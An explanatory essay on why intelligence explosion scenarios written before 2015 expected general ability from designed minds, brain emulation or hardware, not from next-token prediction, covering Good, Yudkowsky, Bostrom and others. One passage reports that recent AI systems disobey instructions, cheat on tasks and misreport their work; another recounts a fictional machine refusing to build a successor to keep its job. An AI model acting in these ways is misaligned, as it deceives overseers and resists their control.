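# Why early intelligence explosion scenarios did not foresee general ability from text prediction

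## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does a language model do?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because machines design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and a small literature followed on what happens once artificial intelligence passes the human level. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Language models were the first machines to come close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work that people do. Writers who followed Good mostly expected general ability to come instead from a mind that engineers would design, artificial evolution, a copied brain, or a program that improved itself. Here, "early scenarios" means the accounts they wrote before 2015.

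### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, and Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests that he may have been the first person to set out the essentials of the scenario.

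Good's paragraph does not explain why a machine that designs better than any human could make something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). People built the first such machine, so it is at most as good as the best machine people can design. It designs better than people do, so it can design a machine better than that one, and therefore better than itself. Chalmers then applies similar reasoning to its successor, and to the one after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

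A series of increasingly intelligent machines can still level off. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20. Good's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, which Chalmers later called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Most of the serious disagreement since has been about whether something like this thesis is true.

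Chalmers also split the argument into three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that, if that happens, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's paragraph is about the third. He dealt with the second only briefly, when answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence because it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good replied, without giving any further reason, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

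The argument is also about what machines could do rather than what they will do. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers calls such obstacles "defeaters" and lists disasters, a lack of motivation, and people actively preventing the research.

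### Whether it happens and how fast

The claims described so far include no timescale. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but that forecast covers only when the process starts, not how fast it then proceeds. Chalmers added time limits to his premises as separate qualifications and deliberately made them loose: "before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

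The best-known argument for great speed is separate from the argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose the speed of computers doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so in theory speed would pass every finite level within four years, although physics would stop it well before that. The designers don't need to become more intelligent for this to happen. Chalmers points out that either explosion could occur without the other, although they would reinforce each other if both occurred.

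*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses a nuclear reactor to pose the same question about intelligence itself. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons to which each neutron leads. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and sustains itself if k is above 1. Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent number would be for an AI system that uses its gains to improve itself further, and describes three cases: an "intelligence fizzle" with k below 1, a steady "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an explosion with k far above 1. Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons arrived late and slowed the chain reaction. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers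 the pile as an illustration and not as evidence about AI, but it shows that a self-sustaining process can grow at very different speeds.

The philosopher Toby Ord has since worked out part of the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He uses "generation time" for the time it takes to get from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If that time stays fixed at three months, for example, only four rounds fit into a year, and capability remains finite at every date however much each round adds. Capability can grow towards infinity at a definite date, the "singularity" of the mathematical models, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The training run for a new system can currently take three months or longer, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Ord leaves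 open whether self-improvement will explode, multiply the speed of progress by some factor, or quickly run out.

Recent definitions tend to include speed. Chalmers's later *The Singularity: A Reply* defines the intelligence explosion as a "rapid" increase, and Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. This usage is now normal, but it combines two claims that need separate support. Someone could accept that machines will one day design better machines without human help and still expect the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI) to last fifty years.

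### Predicting the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which a hypothetical model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Chat assistants write everything this way, one token at a time.

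Training needs a measure of how good the probabilities are. The usual one looks only at the token that actually came next in the text, takes the probability p that the model had given it, and charges a penalty of −log₂ p, in bits. In the textbook example, if the next word is "all", the penalty is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2 bits. If it is "that", the penalty is about 3.6 bits. Some other values:

| Probability given to the token that came | Penalty |
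|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.25 | 2 bits |
| 0.01 | about 6.6 bits |
| 0.0001 | about 13.3 bits |

The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a model does badly if it assigns almost no probability to a token that then appears. The penalties for individual tokens add up to the penalty for the whole text. If three tokens in a row had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the model gave the whole run a probability of 0.00125, or 1 in 800, and the penalties sum to about 9.6 bits, which is −log₂(0.00125). Lowering the total penalty on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability of the text.

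Researchers call the average penalty per token the cross-entropy loss. It does not fall to zero, because nobody can know for certain whether the next word of a stranger's letter will be "Tuesday" or "Thursday". *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that applies the same loss to particle collisions, states that the lowest achievable average equals the entropy of the data, a measure of how unpredictable the data are. A model reaches that minimum only when its probabilities match the true ones, so a model with a higher loss can still improve.

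Good used the same formula in his 1965 paper. In a discussion of what statements mean, he measured the amount of information in a proposition as −log₂ p, where p is the probability somebody had given it. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to handle ordinary language very easily. But he expected it to learn as a child does, from an instructor, through positive and negative reinforcement.

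### From pretraining to post-training

Developers train a modern language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The network starts with random numbers, called weights. For each stretch of text, a computer calculates the penalty for the model's predictions of each next token, calculates what small change to each weight would reduce that penalty, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a vast collection of books, web pages and program code. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at every position.

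Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text, but continuing text well can take a good deal of knowledge. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a page containing the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest reliably, a model needs some way of doing long multiplication. A base model can answer questions if someone arranges the text so that an answer is the likely continuation. Jurafsky and Martin use a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", after which "Charles" and then "Darwin" should be the most probable tokens. Developers have also turned base models into rudimentary assistants by placing sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. Marks and colleagues cite a case from 2021 that used fourteen such conversations.

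Post-training makes this behaviour dependable. Developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, then adjust it to make responses that people prefer more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. For mathematics and programming, they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. This is closer to what Good had in mind, but it starts from a network that has already learned from a great deal of human writing.

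### Why 2015, and what came after

Nobody had seen a language model with broad ability before 2015, though language models themselves are much older. Early ones counted how often one word followed another and predicted the next word from the previous word or handful of words, where current models use thousands. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current models, in 2017. OpenAI's first GPT model followed in 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019. *Hierarchical Shift Mixing* (2026) puts GPT-2's training data at about 40 gigabytes of text. A cut-off at 2017 would work nearly as well, but 2015 leaves a margin and still includes Bostrom's 2014 book. Writers before the cut-off had no broadly capable language model to look at, so whatever they wrote about the route to general ability was a real forecast. From about 2019 onwards, it becomes hard to tell a forecast from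 a description of the latest model.

By late 2026 the descendants of those models do much of the work of building their successors. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The best systems finish AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. But they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. GPT-6 also fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve. Chan and colleagues judge that the resulting gains are not yet large enough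 to set off an intelligence explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

Machines may be starting to design better machines, as Good described, and the machines doing so first learned by predicting human writing. They could hold a conversation years before anyone could trust them with a long task. Very few of the early scenarios, written over half a century, included such a route, even though neural networks, language models and the formula for the loss were all available for much of that time.

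## Where did scenarios written before 2015 expect general ability to come from?

Early authors wrote at length about what a machine would do after it passed the human level, but usually much less about how it would get there. Some expected people to teach it, and some thought building fast enough computers would solve most of the problem. Others wanted to copy the brain, or to design a mind that could take over its own improvement. Most of these plans did not involve human writing. In the rest, it was nearly always something for an already intelligent machine to read.

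### Teaching a child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation. He thought that 10⁹ binary digits of storage would probably be enough, about half of what he estimated for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to fill that storage by hand, provided they discarded none of their work.

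Turing preferred to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the program might be fairly short. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of the right change to make.

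Turing proposed to teach a machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment makes whatever came just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward makes it more likely. He had built one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times.

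Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, through which the teacher could give facts and orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. In one version, the machine starts with a built-in system of logic and labels each statement as, for example, an established fact, a conjecture or the word of an authority. If it has labeled "Everything that teacher says is true" as a fact and the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine combines the two statements and starts the homework.

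The point about channels comes close to one reason for pretraining. A line of verse carries many more bits than a yes or no, which carries at most one, and a language model gets a correction at every token of the line. But the language in Turing's plan comes from a teacher instructing one pupil, much as in Good's plan fifteen years later. Turing ended by suggesting that researchers could start with an abstract activity such as chess, or give the machine good sense organs and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He didn't know which was right and thought they should try both. He never suggested having the machine learn from the encyclopaedia, although he had used it as a measure of storage.

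### Enough computing power

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made "the singularity" a common name for the moment when machines overtake people. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, listed four ways it could happen:

- Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer.
- A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users.
- People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman.
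- Biologists might improve the human brain.

The first three depended largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, which was the main reason Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, by 2023.

Vinge said much less about what the hardware would run. Later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he remarks that people usually imagine superhuman intelligence coming from an AI project, and he recommends networks and human-computer interfaces as more mundane alternatives. He thought the Internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, was moving fastest. Human writing matters on that route because people on a network write to one another. But the people stay in the system and supply the intelligence, so no machine has to learn it from their writing.

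Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate how much hardware would be enough. In a preview chapter of a book, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals about edges and movement, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each comparable detection. So:

- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
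- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS)
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 reached a few million MIPS. He argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, and he expected cheap computers to be powerful enough in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Graphics cards for home computers reached about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second in the first half of that decade, although an arithmetic operation is not quite equivalent to an instruction.

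Some AI researchers thought computers were already fast enough and only ideas were missing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepts that this view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. He describes text programs, like speech and vision programs, as finding meaning by weighing thousands or millions of hypotheses, and he uses this to argue for faster computers.

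In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Hans Moravec whether his argument implied that one could greatly speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. Moravec's calculation gives the size of the computer but doesn't specify what program should run on it.

Moravec's plan for the program began with the body. He thought that the founders of AI research, such as Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy, had made a giant mistake in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He believed that most human skill is unconscious and rests on a vast store of accumulated knowledge. He therefore wanted to develop robots in stages that followed the evolution of the brain, from roughly the level of a lizard through mouse and monkey to human, with abstract reasoning coming last. Pretraining starts instead with text that people have written,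 and much of what Moravec thought could be reached only through the earlier stages turned out to be learnable from that text.

### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what would follow if this became possible before anyone knew how to build a human-level AI. Emulation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence. Hanson compared it to moving a program to a different type of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For a brain, that would mean knowing how its small units behave and modelling each one.

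A copied brain, or upload, would start with everything the original person had learned, including from books, so no machine would have to learn from the books itself. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an article about Hanson's later book on the subject, describes an upload that has the original person's memories, ideas and ways of thinking. Hanson was mostly interested in what would happen after uploads existed. They could copy themselves quickly and cheaply, so wages would fall while total wealth rose, and the uploads that reproduced most would shape the values of later generations.

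In one respect, brain emulation is closer to what happened than most of the alternatives. Hanson expected general ability to come from copying it from people who already had it, without first working out a theory of it. Pretraining does the same, but from people's writing rather than scans of their brains.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also started from the brain, but he was more interested in its principles than in copying a particular brain. In a 2005 book about the singularity and in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he expected brain scans to show how the brain works to engineers, who could then build machines that work in a similar way. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he described people combining their brain power with that of computers, so he did not think of the machines as a separate species.

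Kurzweil's 2012 book describes the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. Some respond to the strokes of a letter, others to whole letters, and others to words. Recognisers also pass predictions down the hierarchy. When someone has read A, P, P and L, the recogniser for "apple" predicts an E and makes the recogniser for E more sensitive. This is next-letter prediction, which resembles how language models are now trained, and Kurzweil treated it as part of how the brain works at every level. But he proposed copying this design from the brain, and didn't suggest that a machine could acquire it by predicting a great deal of text.

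In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that once machines understood language as well as people, they would go through the Internet and master everything that human civilisation knows. By 2012 he could point to Watson, the IBM program that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* the year before with about 200 million pages of documents in its memory. He stressed that Watson had got its knowledge by reading those pages, not from people typing in each fact. His view was closer to what eventually happened than those of the other authors discussed here. Still, IBM's engineers had designed Watson's methods for handling questions and evidence, and the pages mainly supplied knowledge. Kurzweil likewise expected the ability of future machines to come from the brain's design, and expected them to use it to learn from what people had written.

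### Designing a mind that improves itself

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) contains the most detailed of these plans. Yudkowsky thought that AI research suffered from "physics envy", the hope that a single simple principle would explain intelligence. He saw the human mind as a large set of specialised parts that depend on one another, like organs, and thought an AI would need a comparable set. He knew that neural networks could learn many kinds of task, but called them "generically intelligent" rather than generally intelligent. He thought they might help with the first stages of a larger system but could not replace it.

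The design has five layers, and each needs the one below it:

1. **Code** is the program and its data, the counterpart of neurons.
2. **Sensory modalities** are systems like vision, which programmers would largely write by hand. They detect features of the surroundings, and they can also run in reverse to produce mental images.
3. **Concepts** are patterns that the machine draws from its own experience and stores for reuse.
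4. **Thoughts** combine concepts for the moment to build or change a mental image. Yudkowsky's example is imagining a triangular light bulb.
5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky believed that the most damaging mistake in AI was to program one of the higher layers directly. He imagined engineers trying to build a calculator without knowing how addition works, by storing facts such as "two and two make four". To cover the numbers a 32-bit processor handles, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries. Yudkowsky thought that AI programs which stored knowledge as links between words were making a similar mistake, only worse. If someone renamed all the words at random, nobody could tell which had meant "hamburger" and which had meant "chair". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had compared the problem to learning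 Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary.

This amounts to an argument, made seventeen years before GPT-2, against learning from text alone. A language model's tokens are arbitrary labels too, and a base model trained only on text has never seen a hamburger. But Yudkowsky was criticizing small networks of facts that people had written for the purpose. A vast collection of ordinary writing has far more clues about how words relate to one another and to the world than a dictionary does, so the success of language models is evidence against extending his argument to all text.

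Yudkowsky wanted the machine to learn in small virtual worlds, such as a world of moving billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, or a world of program code. His paper describes a lesson on the number five. The machine sees four groups of balls, each with a button, and has to press the button for the group of five. It then gets a signal for success or failure and moves on to another set. It passes after ten correct choices in a row, and the sets must vary enough that it can't memorise the answers.

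Even this could go wrong if the machine took a fixed time to process each ball, because it might learn to pick "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Learning the number five would also require earlier lessons, such as dividing nine pegs among three rooms that have four, three and two holes. Yudkowsky admitted that preparing such a course would take programmers a great deal of effort. Handing the machine finished knowledge "on a silver platter" seemed worse, because it would miss everything it would have learned along the way.

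Language had a small place in this scheme. Yudkowsky thought a machine could form thoughts out of concepts without turning them into sentences, and that real conversation with people "might come much later in development", perhaps as one ordinary skill among many. He predicted that developers would try for conversation as early as possible because it is such an attractive goal, but he didn't expect deliberation to depend on it.

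### When the seed AI would start to improve itself

A seed AI is a mind with these five layers that is also meant to understand and improve its own design. In his paper, Yudkowsky argues that programmers have to build a working mind first, however primitive, because self-improvement isn't much use without some general intelligence. He calls recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". People often picture a cruder start, which he explicitly rejects relying on. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a website where many of these ideas developed, describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and rewrites its own code until it reaches or passes the human level.

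Yudkowsky expected the machine to take over gradually, and divided the change into stages by how much of the improvement came from the machine:

| Stage | What the machine does | What the programmers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up existing code without changing the design | All of the design |
| 2 | Improves a few parts that it understands | Nearly all of the improvement |
| 3 | Does a significant share of the work | Supply nearly all of the creativity |
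| 4 | Makes the same kinds of improvement as people | Still contribute more, through skill or available time |

The machine would then contribute as much as the programmers, and later more. This is the feedback Good described, except that the machine improves its own parts instead of designing a successor. Early on, each gain lets the machine find too few further improvements to continue without help. Open-ended self-improvement begins when the gains at one level always enable the machine to reach the next. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea where that point was or how fast the machine would improve beyond it.

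Yudkowsky also planned to give the machine a special sense for program code, comparable to human vision. He compared human programmers, who lack such a sense, to blind painters who put down one pixel at a time. A machine with this sense might therefore overtake people at programming while still behind them at other things. Programming did become one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI systems took over on a large scale, but they learned it mostly from code that people had already written, and nobody had to design a sense for it.

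The paper is an incomplete guide to Yudkowsky's later views. In a 2006 mailing list message, Yudkowsky wrote that many of the opinions in it had changed, though it was still a decent hypothesis about the evolution of human intelligence. In 2008, Yudkowsky debated Hanson about how knowledge accumulates.

### Bostrom's five paths

Bostrom reviewed most of these ideas in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He described five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. His version of the AI path combines Turing's child machine with the seed AI. He wanted the ability to learn to be part of the system's core design. The system would learn from early on, with help from programmers, and eventually understand itself well enough to write better algorithms.

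Bostrom also considered repeating evolution on a computer. He estimated that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a single year could take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, which he thought even another century of progress in hardware would probably not provide. People might design a search that needed much less computation than natural selection, but nobody could tell how much less. He was confident that emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several of the necessary technologies did not yet exist. He found a seed AI harder to rule out, because somebody with the right insight might in principle write one on an ordinary personal computer, although he thought this unlikely to happen soon. That route depended on finding the insight and did not require a large amount of data or a large computer.

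Bostrom discussed human writing in a later chapter, on the speed of takeoff. He argued that once a machine could read well, it could quickly absorb centuries of human writing, and its abilities might then jump. This is the same idea as Kurzweil's library, but Bostrom used it as a reason to expect a faster takeoff.

| Author | What was to supply general ability | Part played by human writing |
|---|---|---|
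| Turing | A simple learning program and a teacher | None beyond the teacher's lessons |
| Vinge | Mainly better hardware, or people and computers combined | None as training material |
| Moravec | Hardware, and robots developed in evolutionary stages | None as the main source |
| Hanson | Copies of human brains | Only what the copied people had already read |
| Kurzweil | The brain's principles, found by scanning | A library for an intelligent machine |
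| Yudkowsky | Designed modules, virtual lessons, then self-improvement | None at first |
| Bostrom | Several paths, including a seed AI that learns | A library for a machine that can already read |

Bostrom's first chapter shows that much of what later systems used was already available. He recounts how neural networks came back into favour from the 1980s, helped by backpropagation, a method for adjusting the weights in a network of several layers. These networks could learn from examples and find statistical patterns that nobody had pointed out. He places them in a broad family of statistical methods, which he sees as shortcuts towards an ideal reasoner that makes the best possible use of its evidence but needs far too much computation to build.

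The same chapter describes machine translation. Linguists wrote the grammar rules for early systems by hand, separately for each language. Newer systems built statistical models from large collections of texts that existed in two languages, which people had written for other reasons. These systems could learn to translate between languages that their programmers did not speak. Bostrom counted translation and speech recognition among AI's useful but imperfect applications, and he put full understanding of language among the problems that might be as hard as human-level AI. None of the five paths in his next chapter starts from the translation programs.

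## What followed from defining intelligence as power to reach goals?

The translation programs in Bostrom's first chapter learned from human writing, but they had no goals of their own. By then, several of the best-known writers on advanced AI had defined intelligence as the ability to reach goals, sometimes precisely enough to write as a formula. These definitions encouraged people to treat prediction as only one part of a mind and to distrust any resemblance between machines and people.

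### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target a system can hit:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieved.
3. Divide by the total number of outcomes to get a share, p.
4. Take −log₂ p, which gives the optimisation power in bits.

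The share p is the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. Suppose a room has ten lamps, each on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and somebody wants as many lamps lit as possible:

| Lamps lit | Outcomes at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | about 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | about 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | about 0.7 bits |
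| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

Language model training uses the same formula as a penalty, but here an improbable result raises the system's score. The score depends on the ranking, so if the person wanted the room dark, lighting all ten lamps would score 0 bits.

Often nobody knows what a system prefers. Yudkowsky suggested using some of the evidence to infer its preferences, then its power, and then testing both by predicting what it does next. Supposing that a system has a goal is useful only if it makes the whole description of its behaviour shorter. For example, "this coin always lands heads" already describes the coin's behaviour, so adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes the description longer.

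### Efficient and across domains

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so optimisation power alone was not enough. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. It also excludes bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, because neither can build what the other does. A person, by contrast, can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

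Evolution works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it needed billions of years and an enormous number of trials, and the definition uses the word "efficient" to exclude evolution.

Optimisation power measures how rare a result is, which does not always match the skill needed to produce it. One reader asked about a string of ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, although a few lines of code would do it. Far more strings of that length would play as a pleasant song, so writing a song scores lower, even though it is much harder. In the discussion below *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easier only because people see the short program immediately, and that it would be harder for a system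 trying strings at random.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter started from definitions that psychologists had given. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, concluded that most of them described an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turned this into a formula:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)**

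- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **Σ** means adding up over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
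- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program halves it.
- **Υ(π)**, the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about one in a million. The formula therefore favours agents that do well in many simple environments. Deep Blue would score very low. Legg and Hutter thought even a program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it could learn a little in almost any environment.

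Legg and Hutter used rewards because an agent has to find out what its goal is. We can tell a person the goal, but they thought it was too much to assume that a machine would understand language well enough. They compared the problem to training a dog. Language models instead learn language before they are given goals.

### AIXI, a predictor joined to a planner

Υ has a theoretical maximum, which belongs to an ideal agent called AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by combining two existing theories. One was Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, and the other was decision theory, which tells an agent how to act when it knows the probabilities. AIXI works in a loop:

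1. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. It uses them to predict what each possible series of actions would lead to.
3. The planner chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.
4. The environment responds, and the loop starts again with a longer history.

A game from Legg and Hutter shows why they wanted a planner. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. If it rests for the first two turns, it earns 1/32 and then 1/64, or 3/64 in total. If it climbs on the first turn, it earns nothing, but it earns 1/4, or 16/64, when it slides down on the second. A perfect predictor could forecast these rewards, but something else has to compare the totals and decide to climb.

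Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can find the shortest program for everything. Hutter also described a version limited to programs of l bits that run for a time t, but its computing time grows as t · 2^l. For l = 100, 2^l is about 10³⁰. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a practical approximation that keeps AIXI's two parts, with a simpler predictor and a search through possible actions.

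Hutter regarded sequence prediction as solved in principle, since Solomonoff's theory gave an optimal method for anyone with unlimited computing power. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls sequence prediction problems "passive". Legg and Hutter criticised a test based on predicting sequences for this passivity, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". They also doubted that a program that compressed text very well would easily become a general AI.

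So the theory contained a general predictor, which could in principle have learned from text. But the predictor was one component of an agent, and nothing in the formula made human writing more useful than any other data. Language models showed how much a rough predictor could do without a planner when the people who wrote its data had already done a great deal of planning and reasoning.

### Counting what the system was given

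The two definitions differ on resources. Yudkowsky wanted to define intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources a system used. Legg and Hutter thought that efficiency mattered in practice but did not belong in the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's division made little sense. He proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. The output would be a system's performance on a task, and the inputs would be the system's features and everything it had to work with. One could then ask how much a little more of any one input would improve performance.

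Yudkowsky called his division "very naive" in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller, so it is probably much better designed. He did not think economics had solved the problem. Economists can use market prices to add up different inputs, but somebody has to be intelligent enough to set sensible prices. Inputs such as memories and ideas are also hard to count, because a second copy of the same file adds almost nothing.

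Hanson's proposal suits language models better. Researchers now routinely describe a model's loss as a function of its size, the amount of training text and the computing power, which is a kind of production function. It includes human writing as an input whose value can be measured. Yudkowsky's measure accounts for resources only in general terms, and Υ has no term for such an input.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a related objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone does not show how intelligent the system is. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were. If two students earn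 the same exam mark, one after ten worked examples and the other after ten million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of Chollet's objection. They described the psychologists' distinction between fluid intelligence, used for new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which comes from accumulated knowledge. They also noted that an agent that learns quickly scores better on Υ. But the objection still applies to Υ, because the formula doesn't subtract anything for what an agent already knew. Legg and Hutter accepted that an impossibly large table of prepared answers could score very highly.

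By Chollet's standard, a base model looks less intelligent than its skills suggest, because it learned them from far more text than any person could read. His definition may well be a better account of intelligence, but for forecasting it matters that a system with enough data can gain very broad skills without learning efficiently. In most early scenarios, an efficient learner came first and broad skills followed.

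### Goals and origins

These definitions made goals part of the concept of intelligence. Hutter listed language, creativity and pattern recognition among the aspects of intelligence, and argued that most or all of these aspects could be expressed as maximising some measure of success, so it was enough to study AI that pursued goals. Legg and Hutter allowed that an agent might be intelligent without a goal, but thought that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

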